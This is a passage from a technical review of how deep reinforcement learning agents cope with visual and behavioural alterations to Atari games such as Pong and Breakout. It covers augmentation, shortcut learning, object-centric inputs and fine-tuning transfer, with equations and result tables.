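All this supports the main objection to augmentation as a solution: it adds known cases to the training set without teaching the agent to handle visual changes in general. The best evidence against this objection comes from agents trained on many different appearances.

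Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues, in *Investigating Deep Q-Network Agent Sensibility to Texture Changes on FPS Games*, made four versions of a room from the shooting game Doom, with the same task but different surfaces or a different-looking monster. They trained a DQN on each version and tested it on all four. With one exception, the agents failed on every version they had not been trained on. The failing agents mostly stood still or moved at random, firing continuously.

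Serafim and colleagues contrast this with Chaplot and Lample's earlier Doom agents, which trained on many random textures and coped with textures they had never seen. A plausible reason is that a network can fit one or two appearances separately, but with many it does better to rely on what they have in common. If so, adding only inverted frames to Pong is a poor test of how much varied training images help.

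Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence in *VIGOR*. They trained agents to control simulated bodies and robot arms in clean scenes, then tested them without further training on seven kinds of visual change, such as new backgrounds and lighting. Their agent encodes each picture as a list of numbers, predicts how that list will change after each action, and uses the predictions to plan.

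During training, half of each batch of pictures gets only a small random shift, while the other half also gets a strong alteration, normally an unrelated photograph blended into the frame. The loss then requires the network to respond to both in the same way. If $x$ is the lightly shifted picture, $\tilde x$ its strongly altered version and $h$ the encoder, one of the added terms is

$$L=\left\lVert\frac{h(\tilde x)}{\lVert h(\tilde x)\rVert}-\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

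Another term requires predictions that start from altered pictures to match the encodings of lightly shifted later ones.

On the altered scenes, VIGOR averaged 778 points in the body-control tasks and 132 in the robot-arm tasks, compared with 599 and 40 for TD-MPC2, the agent it builds on. Filtering the pictures with random weights or removing random bands of spatial frequencies also worked well, so the benefit did not depend on blending in photographs. The tolerance is unlikely to come only from memorising particular cases, since three such different kinds of training produced it.

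Altering the pictures was not enough on its own. When Park and colleagues removed both agreement terms, the agent scored 76% of VIGOR's full score in the body-control tasks they checked, and only 33% in the robot-arm tasks. Strongly altering every picture in the batch also lowered the score, to 48% of the full score in the body-control tasks. Too few recognisable pictures can impair learning, as with the DQN that learned Breakout under constant noise.

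These agents plan ahead, which a DQN doesn't do, so the result may not carry over directly. But the same tests included simpler agents that don't plan, and among them stronger augmentation also went with better scores. DrQ-v2, which uses only small shifts, averaged 626 points in one set of tasks and 41 in the other, while SRM, which masks random frequency bands, averaged 752 and 92.

Park and colleagues designed VIGOR to handle changes in appearance, but unseen camera rotations remained difficult for it. This matches Korkmaz's results for rotated Pong screens. The limitation matters less for noise and inversion because they leave every object in place.

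None of these experiments trained a Pong agent on a wide range of alterations and then tested it on noise or inversion it had never seen. Such a test would need carefully chosen training alterations. For example, filtering with random weights reverses light and dark whenever the weights add up to a negative number, so an agent trained that way would already have trained on something close to inverted Pong.

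## The view that the agent never learned to track the objects

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down the screen. A network can therefore learn to estimate the ball's height from that paddle alone and still win on clean frames. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts reward in training but isn't what the network is meant to learn.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Quentin Delfosse, Jannis Blüml and colleagues argue that Atari agents commonly rely on shortcuts and therefore fail after changes that people hardly notice. If they are right, more robust filters and more varied training images would not be enough, because the agent never learned to play by watching the ball.

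### Changing a game through its memory

Delfosse and colleagues tested agents with HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The console's memory holds the positions of objects and, in many games, their colours. HackAtari overwrites some of these values while the emulator runs and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. For example, a program can hold a paddle still by writing its old position back before each new frame. Editing the picture would not stop the paddle, because the game would still move it.

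These are the scores of their DQN agents, which trained only on the original games. In River Raid, the player flies a jet over a river.

| Game | Alteration | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Recoloured boxer | 92 | −2 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 123 | 4 |
| Breakout | All bricks red | 123 | 144 |
| River Raid | New colours | 14,030 | 439 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent | 19 | −15 |

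The first four alterations are visual shifts, but the one in Pong changes only the opponent's behaviour and leaves every object looking the same. The table thus combines two kinds of failure that need separate explanations.

### When the opponent stands still

In the altered Pong, the opponent stops while the ball flies towards the agent and moves again only after the agent hits it. This shouldn't make the game harder, since the opponent starts late on every return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* cites earlier work in which agents trained on such altered versions scored as well as on the originals.

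A simple model shows why the change could still ruin a trained agent. Let $y_b$ be the height of the ball and $y_o$ the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent aims its own paddle at a mixture of the two:

$$\hat y=\alpha\,y_b+(1-\alpha)\,y_o$$

In the original game $y_o$ is close to $y_b$, so every value of $\alpha$ gives nearly the same aim and the training loss barely differs between them. When the opponent stands still, the aim is off by $(1-\alpha)\,|y_o-y_b|$. The agent's paddle is about 16 raw pixels tall, so it can still hit the ball when its centre is about 8 pixels off. If the opponent has stopped 60 pixels from the ball's height, an agent with $\alpha=0.9$ is off by 6 pixels and returns the ball. An agent with $\alpha=0.5$, which would have looked equally good on the original game, is off by 30 pixels and misses.

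Real agents do differ this much. In tests by Delfosse and colleagues, IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6 against the still opponent. Random play scores −20.6, so IMPALA kept about 90% of its margin over random play, while the DQN kept about 14%. IMPALA also kept more of its score than the DQN did in recoloured Breakout, where IMPALA's score fell from 303 to 76.

The damage varies even among DQNs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, which shares several authors with the study by Delfosse and colleagues, reports that a DQN's score fell from 21 to 3.44, a C51 agent's only from 20.81 to 18, and a PPO agent's from 21 to −4.38. The DQN's score was still positive, meaning it won more points than it lost, which it could hardly have done if it ignored the ball completely. Korkmaz's sensitivity maps also suggest that the agent makes some use of the ball, since on normal frames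 they centre on the place where its paddle moves to meet the ball.

The researchers ran those tests without the emulator's random repetition of actions, so a few similar rallies may have decided each score. With random repetition on, C51's score fell from 10.75 on the original game to 1.25 against the still opponent, while the DQN's fell from 16.56 to −3.94. C51's apparent robustness therefore depended partly on the test conditions.

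The agent most likely loses because it relies on the opponent's paddle, but this may not be the only reason. An opponent that starts late may return the ball from unusual positions and at angles the agent has rarely practised. Even an agent that tracks the ball could then lose points because the rallies are unfamiliar.

### How people coped

Delfosse and colleagues also had people play the games, and analysed the results of 128 of the 160 participants. In Pong, they averaged −15.19 on the original game and −12.2 against the still opponent, so the change seems to have made the game slightly easier for them. On the altered version they scored higher than a DQN that had been 34 points ahead of them on the original.

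But the participants could barely play Pong to begin with. On the original game, they scored only about five points above random play, far below the human scores of −3 and 15 that earlier DQN research used for comparison. Their scores had little room to fall, so the results can't show whether a good human player would keep a high score on the altered game. The study does support the narrower claim that the DQN's collapse can't be due to the altered game being harder.

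### What a new colour means to a network that receives only greys

Recolouring an object affects a DQN only through the object's brightness. The usual conversion from red, green and blue is

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

Converting the picture to greyscale turns pure red into 76, pure green into 150 and pure blue into 29 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some obvious colour changes disappear in this conversion. Pong's paddles are green and orange on the emulator's screen, but both have a brightness of about 147 or 148, so swapping their colours would change the DQN's input by about one grey level. Subtracting 50 from both the green and blue values of an object makes it look somewhat redder to a person but 35 grey levels darker in the network's input. People therefore can't reliably judge by eye how much a recolouring changes what a DQN receives.

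A new colour can also reverse an object's contrast with its surroundings. If the white boxer in Boxing turns pure red, its brightness drops from more than 200 to 76. If the ring's brightness lies between those values, the boxer becomes darker than the background. Filters that detect bright shapes would stop responding to it, as they do on inverted frames.

The results for River Raid fit well with the explanation that the agent's filters need certain contrasts, which some colours would preserve and others would not. In the same tests where the Pong DQN scored 3.44, the River Raid DQN scored 8,987 with the original colours. It scored 221 and 241 with two other sets of colours, but 7,043 with a third. All three sets leave the game's logic unchanged, so if the agent failed because it had no notion of objects, it is hard to see why the third set did so little damage. Comparing the brightness values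 in the three sets would be an easy way to check the contrast explanation.

The shortcut view has even more trouble explaining results from Breakout. Delfosse and colleagues found that turning the bricks red did not hurt their DQN, but turning the paddle and ball red cut its score from 123 to 4. Beylier and colleagues, however, found DQNs that failed when the bricks changed colour. A good player should watch the paddle and ball, and changing their colour could only have had this effect if the agent had been using them. The drop in score is therefore evidence that the agent depended on the right objects and lost them when their brightness changed.

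### Agents that receive objects instead of the full picture

If pixel agents fail because they never learned to pick out objects, supplying the objects should help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* tests this with a method called OCCAM, which blacks out everything outside the objects' bounding boxes before the picture reaches the network. One version, the object mask, keeps the original brightness inside the boxes. Another, the binary mask, turns each box solid white. A third, called planes, puts each type of object in a separate binary image.

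For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on the full greyscale picture and on a list of object properties, such as positions, with no picture. All of these were PPO agents, not DQNs. They trained on the original games for 40 million frames, with three runs per input format, and each agent then played ten games of each version. The scores are interquartile means, the averages of the middle half of the results.

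| Game | Full picture | Object masks | Binary masks | List of properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 96 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Boxing, red player and blue opponent | −2 | 77 | 96 | 100 |
| Breakout, original | 290 | 324 | 360 | 49 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 52 | 171 | 349 | 47 |
| Pong, original | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, still opponent | −4 | 20 | 11 | −21 |

The agents with binary masks or lists hardly noticed the new colours, but this tells us little about what they had learned. A binary mask contains no colour, so if the software still finds every object, the network receives the same input as before:

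$$m(x')=m(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a\mid m(x'))=\pi(a\mid m(x))$$

The software was *OCAtari* (2023), a tool that lists the objects in Atari games. It can read their positions from the emulator's memory, so changing the colours does not affect them. An older approach, described in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson, 2020), would not have had this protection because it made object masks from the colours and locations of pixels. A detector that searches for a white boxer can miss a red one, and even a perfect player that relied on the detector could not then play well.

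Object masks do let colour through, and the agents that used them fell between the other groups. One reason may be that a recoloured object on a black background is always brighter than its surroundings, so its contrast can change in size but can't reverse, as it can on the full picture. This again suggests that the full-picture agents failed to detect the objects, although the researchers didn't design the experiment to test that.

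The comparison is more surprising in Pong, where a mask removes very little because the background is already a uniform grey. Against the still opponent, agents scored −4.38 from the full picture and 20 from object masks. The mask mainly turns the grey black, which raises the difference in brightness between ball and background from 149 to 236 at JAXAtari's values. The researchers suggest that networks learn whichever useful feature is easiest to extract, and that masking makes the ball's position easier to extract than the opponent's.

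Contrast can't be the only explanation, though. Binary masks also show the ball at full contrast, but agents trained on them averaged only 11.25, with a 95% interval from −2 to 20. With only three training runs, such a wide interval may mean that some agents learned the shortcut and others didn't. The object-mask agents' score also fell, from 20 to 12.06, when the emulator repeated actions at random, while the full-picture agents' score fell to −7.06. Masks still helped a lot under these conditions, and the planes version did best, with 16.88.

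The clearest evidence for shortcuts comes from the agents given lists of object properties instead of images. They received the ball's position directly and scored a perfect 21 on the original game, but they lost every point when the opponent stood still. When the researchers hid the opponent from the list, these agents scored −20.88, while all the masked agents still scored 21. An agent can therefore have perfect information about the ball and not learn to use it. These agents also scored 100 in recoloured Boxing, so an agent can cope with new colours and still rely on shortcuts.

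Object masks also don't guarantee a sensible strategy. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still at the edge of the screen, so crossing the road should be trivial. Agents with object masks and binary masks scored 0 there, compared with 33 in normal traffic.

In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) extended this work and found that agents given images of the detected objects along with the raw pixels were more robust than agents given only the pixels.

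### Positions relative to the agent's paddle

Exact positions may not be enough even when nothing changes but the display. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that receive each object's position on the screen with agents that receive its position relative to the player. If $p_i$ is the position of object $i$ and $p_\psi$ that of the agent's paddle, the relative position is

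$$\Delta p_i=p_i-p_\psi$$

Suppose the ball is at height 80 and the paddle at height 95. If the whole picture moves by 5 pixels, the heights become 85 and 100, but the difference is still −15. The velocities, also taken relative to the paddle, don't change either, so the agent's input and action probabilities stay the same.

Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO agents on each kind of input. The agents used either fully connected layers or a transformer, which relates every object in the list to every other. They shifted the picture by trimming a random part of its empty border, and added the same offset to the coordinates for agents that receive lists. In a second test, they hid the opponent. The table gives average Pong scores over five training runs.

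| Input | Network | Original | Shifted | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 17 | −19 | 17 |
| Screen positions | Fully connected | 18 | −9 | −19 |
| Screen positions | Transformer | 18 | −15 | −20 |
| Relative positions | Fully connected | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Relative positions | Transformer | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The pixel agent's score of 17 with a hidden opponent can't show that pixel agents ignore the opponent's paddle. As Delfosse and colleagues describe it, this alteration only removes the opponent from the list of objects, so an agent that reads the screen plays the normal game.

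The two agents given screen positions failed on the shifted picture even though their input included the ball's exact position. They had learned responses to particular coordinates, and the shift made those coordinates wrong. Both fully connected agents, including the one given relative positions, also scored −21 when only the order of the objects in the list was changed. Failure after a change of display therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks information about the objects.

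Using relative positions rules out the failure under shifts by design, but the results with the hidden opponent reflect what the agents learned. It is unclear why these agents could play without seeing the opponent, because their input also included its relative height, which would have served as a shortcut just as well. The transformer with relative positions also played the original game less well, and Derstroff and colleagues suspect this is because it lacked absolute positions.

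They did not test noise or new colours, and they assumed a perfect object detector throughout. Neither change would affect a detector that reads positions from the game's memory, because the stored positions stay the same. But a detector that works from the screen would have to find a ball of about two pixels among the noise, as the first layer of a DQN must.

### A shortcut or a blinded detector

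An agent's choice of action can be split into two steps:

$$a=g(d(x))$$

Here $d$ is a detector that turns the picture $x$ into information about the objects, and $g$ is a rule that uses this information to pick a move. A shortcut is a fault in $g$, which relies on the wrong object, while a blinded detector is a fault in $d$.

Suppose $g$ is perfect and always moves the paddle towards the ball. If the colours are inverted and the filters for small bright objects stop responding, $d$ no longer detects the ball. $g$ then receives the same input whatever happens on the screen, and the agent would lose about as badly as the DQN that Hsu and colleagues tested. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle would also fail, because inversion reverses that paddle's contrast too. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent learned to follow the ball or the opponent's paddle.

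The shortcut of relying on the opponent's paddle might even help with noise. The paddle covers about 12 pixels of the shrunken picture and is about 0.24 brighter than the background, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its signal strength, by the measure used for first-layer filters, is about 0.8, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 for the ball. The paddle should be slightly easier to find in noise, so relying on it doesn't explain why noise does so much damage. The DQN's score of −15.9 on noisy frames is close to the −15 that another DQN scored against the still opponent, but the two results may have different causes.

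Altering one object at a time would distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what to expect from two idealised agents, one that tracks only the ball and one that follows only the opponent's paddle. "Erased" means painted over with the background grey.

| Change to the picture | Tracks the ball | Follows the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's paddle erased | Plays on | Fails |
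| Ball erased | Fails | Plays on |
| Only the ball inverted | Fails if its filters need a bright ball | Plays on |
| Everything inverted | Fails if its filters need bright objects | Fails if its filters need bright objects |

An agent that uses both cues would fall somewhere in between. For a DQN, the researcher has to change the picture itself, not just a list of objects. HackAtari supports changes to both appearance and behaviour, as does *JAXtari* (2026), a fast Atari suite built partly to study shortcut learning.

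A further test would remove the shortcut during training. A DQN could learn Pong against an opponent that often stands still, so that the opponent's paddle no longer reveals where the ball is, and then play with noisy and colour-inverted frames without retraining. If shortcuts cause the failure, this agent should do much better than an ordinary DQN. If it loses just as badly, the problem is how the network detects the ball.

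## What carries over when a Pong agent is retrained on altered frames

An agent that fails on an altered game before retraining may still learn it faster than an agent trained from scratch. In Pong, this happens with noise but not with inverted colours, even though inversion is easier to undo than noise.

When Hsu and colleagues continued training a network from its clean-Pong weights, it learned noisy Pong at least twice as well, by their measure, as one trained from scratch, but it learned inverted Pong hardly at all. These results would have been hard to predict from the zero-shot scores of −15.9 on noisy frames and −20.9 on inverted ones.

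### The transfer score

That measure, the transfer score, comes from *Progressive Neural Networks*. Take an agent's average score per game over its whole training run on the altered game, which corresponds to the area $A$ under its learning curve, and divide it by the same figure for a network trained from scratch:

$$T=\frac{A_{\text{pretrained}}}{A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

A score above 1 means that the earlier training helped, and a score below 1 means that it hurt.

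Suppose a new network stays at −21 for 4 million frames, climbs steadily to 20 over the next 2 million and stays there until the run ends at 10 million. A pretrained network starts the same climb after 1 million frames. Their average scores over the run, measured in points above −21, are 20.5 and 32.8, so $T = 32.8/20.5 = 1.6$. An agent that played at 20 from the first frame would have a $T$ of 2.

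Scores need to be counted from −21 because the raw Pong averages are −0.5 and 11.8, which give a meaningless ratio of −23.6. Neither *Progressive Neural Networks* nor Hsu and colleagues explain how they dealt with negative scores. The same problem shows up in a related measure, $T-1$, which Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) used in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*. It can't fall below −1 if both areas are positive, yet their values for Pong go down to −3.08. Pong transfer scores are therefore safer as a guide to whether transfer helps or hurts than as exact ratios.

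Both Pong studies also clip high scores at 2 when they display them, so a 2 means "2 or more".

### What the 2016 comparisons isolate

In the 2016 study, agents trained on clean, noisy or horizontally flipped Pong, then moved to other versions, including ones with a black or white background, a zoomed picture or various flips. The table gives transfer scores as percentages, pooled over all these pairs of games.

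| Network on the new game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One column, trained from scratch | 100 | 100 |
| Pretrained, only the output layer retrained | 35 | 7 |
| Pretrained, whole network retrained | 181 | 160 |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 | 131 |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 | 169 |
| Progressive network, three columns | 222 | 183 |

These figures can't have been clipped, because a mean of 222% is impossible if no score exceeds 200%.

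Retraining only the output layer tests whether the old features are good enough unchanged. Usually they weren't. The median was 7%, so most of these agents barely learned, but the mean was five times the median, so a few pairs of games must have gone much better. Retraining the whole network raised the median to 160%, so the old weights were a good starting point even when the features they produced were not good enough to use unchanged.

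The frozen random column makes it possible to separate the effect of learned knowledge from the effect of a larger network. It has never been trained on any game, but the extra features it gives the new column raised performance to 134% of that from training from scratch. A two-column progressive network, which has the same layout but a trained first column, reached 209%. The difference of 75 percentage points, or 38 by the median, is due to what the first column had learned.

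Progressive networks also beat ordinary fine-tuning, though only by 9 points in the median. Keeping the old features intact seems to have helped a lot in some pairs of games but little in most.

None of the target games had inverted colours, and the averages combine noisy games with flipped and zoomed ones. Selecting the best three of 25 runs also favours any method that fails often but sometimes succeeds, so it may have made fine-tuning look better than it is.

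### Fine-tuning on noise and on inversion

Hsu and colleagues trained a DQN on clean Pong, then continued training it on four altered versions: Gaussian noise, a fixed grid of lines, a picture shrunk to 75% with a black border, and inverted colours. They reported each alteration separately, and each transfer score comes from three runs.

| Method | Noise | Grid | Scaling | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
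| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial method, source agent trained on clean frames | 2 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| Adversarial method, source agent also trained on inverted frames | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the new network averaged 20.5 points above −21, as in the example, a score of 0.12 would mean the fine-tuned agent averaged about −18.5 over the whole run. Hsu and colleagues describe that agent as failing to learn the game.

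Part of the difference between the noise and inversion scores comes from the denominator, $A_{\text{scratch}}$. Noise makes Pong harder to learn from scratch, which lowers $A_{\text{scratch}}$ and raises the transfer score of any agent with a head start. Inversion after preprocessing leaves the game about as learnable as before, so a pretrained agent has less to gain. This can explain an inversion score near 1, but not the score of 0.12, which means that the old weights hindered learning.

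Pretraining is not always harmful, and it helped when a game became harder but the picture stayed almost the same. Hsu and colleagues trained agents on their own version of Breakout with a paddle 30 pixels wide, then shrank the paddle to 20, 10 or 5 pixels. Ordinary fine-tuning worked very well, and the pretrained agents settled within a million steps, well ahead of new networks.

### New eyes for old value layers

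The adversarial method keeps the part of the agent that estimates action values and trains a new visual part to work with it. It uses the same kind of training signal as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks learn by competing.

1. Train a DQN on clean Pong and split it into an encoder $F_s$, which turns a picture into features, and a predictor $V_s$, which turns features into action values. Then freeze both.
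2. Create a second encoder $F_t$ for the altered game.
3. Train a domain classifier $D$ to estimate the probability that a set of features came from $F_s$ looking at clean frames rather than from $F_t$ looking at altered ones.
4. Train $F_t$ to make the classifier wrong.
5. Play the altered game with $V_s(F_t(x))$, the old predictor behind the new encoder.

For a clean frame $x_s$ and an altered frame $x_t$, the losses for the classifier and the new encoder are

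$$L_D=-\log D(F_s(x_s))-\log\big(1-D(F_t(x_t))\big),\qquad L_G=-\log D(F_t(x_t))$$

If the classifier gives the altered frame's features a 20% chance of being clean, $L_G$ is 1.61. If it can do no better than chance, it gives them 50%, and $L_G$ falls to 0.69. For inverted Pong, a copy of the old encoder with its first layer corrected for inversion would reduce the classifier to chance, because its features would be identical to the clean ones.

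The classifier compares collections of features, not matching pairs of frames, so success isn't guaranteed. A well-played game also puts the ball and paddles in different places from a badly played one, and the classifier could detect that difference instead of the colours. Hsu and colleagues don't specify how much ordinary Q-learning accompanies the adversarial step.

Still, the method raised the score on inverted frames from 0.12 to 1.47 using a source agent trained only on clean Pong. That agent's value layers were evidently still useful, although fine-tuning started with the same layers and did not benefit from them.

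The 2 in the last row of the inversion column is weak evidence of transfer, because that source agent had already trained on inverted frames. The gains on the grid and on scaling are better evidence for augmentation, since the agent had trained on neither. A separate comparison on noise with σ = 50 left out the adversarial step. After equal training, the agent pretrained with some inverted frames scored higher than both a clean-trained agent and a new network. The published table doesn't include this comparison for the other alterations, so we can't tell how much of the gain on those depended on the adversarial step.

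### A starting point on the wrong side

Why should a network that is one sign change away from perfect play learn more slowly than a random one? Distance is part of the answer. To correct a filter for inversion, training has to move its weights from $w$ to $-w$, a distance of $2\lVert w\rVert$. A random filter $w_0$ with 256 weights is almost at right angles to $w$, so its distance from the same target is about

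$$\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert w_0\rVert^2}$$

or $1.4\lVert w\rVert$ if the two have the same length. The trained filter therefore starts further from the corrected one than a random filter does. A new network also has no old layers above that need this particular filter, so it can settle for any set of features that works.

Noise doesn't require such a reversal. Its errors average zero, so each filter's mean response before the ReLU is the same as on clean frames, and the weights need adjusting rather than replacing. This explains the direction of both results but not the size of the failure on inverted frames. Three mechanisms could slow retraining on inverted frames further: units that stop learning, wrong action values that degrade the experience the agent learns from, and poor solutions that training can't escape.

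### Units that stop learning

A first-layer filter that outputs zero on every frame receives no gradient, so it keeps outputting zero, but a unit in a later layer that always outputs zero can recover if the weights in earlier layers change.

Inversion could leave many units in the later layers inactive for the whole game and others permanently active. Over plain background of brightness $m$, it changes a filter's response by $(1-2m)\sum_i w_i$, which is $0.32\sum_i w_i$ at Pong's usual grey. This change is the same on every frame, and the later layers receive it from hundreds of positions at once.

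Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, a follow-up to the work on Pong agents with random filters, measured how strongly such constant shifts affect learning. The relevant quantity is the offset, the distance of the average input from zero divided by the spread of the inputs around that average:

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\text{mean}\rVert}{\sqrt{\text{total variance}}}$$

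A large offset means the inputs lie close together and far from zero, so most units respond to all of them or to none. Pong's static screen gives it an offset of about 25, compared with 3.3 for Breakout and 1.6 for Space Invaders.

In Norton's Pong agents, which learned with PPO, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the first trained layer were still active at the end of training. Subtracting the average screen from every frame raised this to between 59 and 63. All agents trained with the subtraction reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none trained without it did so within 50 million. Norton then used unaltered frames and added a fixed list of numbers to the output of the random filters. When this raised the offset, 2 or 3 units stayed active, compared with 56 to 63 when it lowered the offset.

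By the same formula, inversion raises a Pong picture's offset and noise lowers it. Inversion raises the background from 0.34 to 0.66 without changing the spread, so the offset grows, almost doubling if the white walls at the top and bottom of the court are ignored. Fresh noise increases the spread without changing the average. With σ = 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, the offset falls from 25 to between 5 and 8. Fresh noise would thus occasionally switch on silent units, which lets training update them, but frozen noise wouldn't.

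However, a new network learns inverted Pong despite the same large offset. Norton found that agents with trainable filters lower their offset early in training. For the offset to explain a pretrained network's difficulty, that network would have to be less able to lower it, perhaps because its thresholds were set for the old background. Nobody has counted a DQN's active units before and after inversion to check this.

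Other work supports parts of the mechanism. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that units that became inactive tended to stay inactive. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), a small network memorised random labels for pictures of digits, and the number of dead units rose sharply immediately after the labels changed. Unlike inversion, that experiment left the pictures unchanged. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that whether a unit counts as dormant depends on the inputs used to check it, so inversion might also activate units that were silent on clean frames.

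It is also unclear how much silent units matter. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves open whether they cause a network to stop learning or merely accompany it. Norton kept more units active in Breakout by cutting one layer's learning rate by a factor of 49. Those agents scored lower, but the smaller learning rate may have slowed their learning.

Subtracting the average screen would make a good test for Pong, because it turns inversion into a pure change of sign:

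$$(1-x)-\overline{(1-x)}=-(x-\bar x)$$

When the background is zero in both clean and inverted Pong, only the contrast of the objects differs. If a DQN pretrained and fine-tuned on such frames learned inverted Pong quickly, the shift in background brightness would have caused the earlier failure; if it still failed, the reversed contrast would be the cause.

### Wrong values and missing experience

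A DQN's actions determine its training data, so mistaken action values also degrade the data it learns from. Suppose that on inverted frames the pretrained network gives one of the "up" actions a value 0.5 above all the others, wherever the ball is. If one action in ten is chosen at random, the agent moves down on about 3% of its steps. The chance of three downward moves in a row is roughly 1 in 27,000, compared with 1 in 27 for an agent that acts entirely at random. The replay memory fills with lost rallies and contains almost no examples of a ball returned from the bottom of the screen.

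A new network also rates one action highest, but its value estimates are nearly equal, so small updates keep changing which action is rated highest, and the agent tries them all. On noisy frames, an agent with a pretrained network still wins some rallies, so its replay memory contains successes to learn from.

If the new network began with purely random actions and the pretrained one didn't, that difference alone could account for much of the gap. Hsu and colleagues kept random actions at a constant 10% for all agents in their comparison on σ = 50 noise, but they don't give the rate for the runs behind the transfer scores. Retraining the agent on inverted frames with more random play at the start would be a simple way to test this.

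### Poor solutions that training can't leave

*Progressive Neural Networks* suggested that old features lead to a poor local minimum in transfer between different Atari games. That explanation needs some adapting for inverted Pong, because an agent stuck in a mediocre strategy would have a mediocre score, but this agent lost nearly every point. The DQN's training loss measures how well the network predicts reward, not how well it plays. An agent that always loses can predict the lost points accurately, so its training loss will be low and there will be little pressure to change.

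The best evidence for poor solutions comes from Breakout. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained agents with A3C and then added small decorations to the screen: a rectangle the size of a brick, a square that moved occasionally, green lines, or diagonals. Agents that had scored over 400 points before the change scored at most 3 after it.

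Gamrian and Goldberg then retrained the networks for 60 million frames, with various combinations of frozen, fine-tuned and newly randomised layers. Even in the best cases, retraining took as long as training from scratch. With the single rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the pretrained ones struggled to pass 200 and their scores varied widely between runs.

Adding a small rectangle leaves almost all of the picture unchanged, so it can't deactivate units throughout the network as inversion might. These agents also played reasonably well after retraining and then stopped improving, as one would expect if they were stuck in a poor local minimum. Gamrian and Goldberg themselves blame overfitting to the original pictures.

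The agent's weights again still held the skill needed to play. Researchers trained a GAN on 100,000 frames of the altered game to translate decorated frames back into the original style, then ran the original agent, unchanged, on the translated frames. It scored between 300 and 362, compared with 302 on the original game. Each score comes from a single test game, and the researchers used the game score to choose the best translator, but the rise from 3 points or fewer is far too large to be chance.

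### When fine-tuning hurts on the same game

Sabatelli and Geurts found that fine-tuning a DQN can do harm even when the game has not changed. They used Catch, in which a paddle at the bottom of a 21×21 grid has to catch a falling ball, in four versions: the standard game, one with a narrower paddle, one with random pixel values around the ball and paddle, and one turned upside down. The table shows their results converted into transfer scores.

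| Version of Catch | Pretrained on standard Catch, fine-tuned | Pretrained on the same version, fine-tuned | Pretrained on the same version, only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Narrow paddle | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Random pixels | 0.51 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Upside down | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1.06 |

No transfer between different versions scored above 1. The score of 1.39 is less good than it looks, because that agent learned fast at first but ended up catching only about 80% of the balls, while a new network caught nearly all of them.

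Sabatelli and Geurts replaced the output layer with random weights before each run, and they think the mismatch between this new layer and the old ones caused the problems in retraining. A random output layer makes large errors, and training on those errors changes features in the lower layers that already worked. If the lower layers stay fixed, the output layer can adapt to them, and the agent recovers almost at once.

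In inverted Pong, the early filters pass wrong responses to later layers that were already good, and the resulting errors can damage those layers before the filters improve. On noisy frames, the responses are closer to those the later layers were trained on, so retraining does less damage. This explanation is consistent with both transfer scores and with the success of the adversarial method, which protects the old value layers by freezing them. Wrong action values left over from clean Pong also don't seem to be the whole problem, because Sabatelli and Geurts discarded the old output layer and still saw negative transfer.

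The result on random pixels seems to contradict the score of 2 for noisy Pong, possibly because the random pixels could take any value from 0 to 255. Their standard deviation was about 74, nearly five times that of the noise in the zero-shot Pong test. The Catch agents' new output layer may also have removed a benefit that the Pong agents kept.

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) reported more favourable results in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering*. They took agents trained with an improved DQN on the default versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, and fine-tuned them on the other versions built into the game cartridges. Including the defaults, there were 72 environments. In most cases, the fine-tuned agents outscored both the agents before fine-tuning and new networks trained for equally long.

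Two differences probably explain much of this. First, most of the versions change the rules or how objects behave but keep the familiar picture, as with the shrinking paddle in Breakout. Second, the fine-tuning lasted only 10 million steps, a twentieth of the usual training, and a head start matters most early in training. Some of the Catch agents likewise led early and fell behind later. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues also adjusted the training settings for fine-tuning, so some of the failures elsewhere may reflect settings that suited new networks better.

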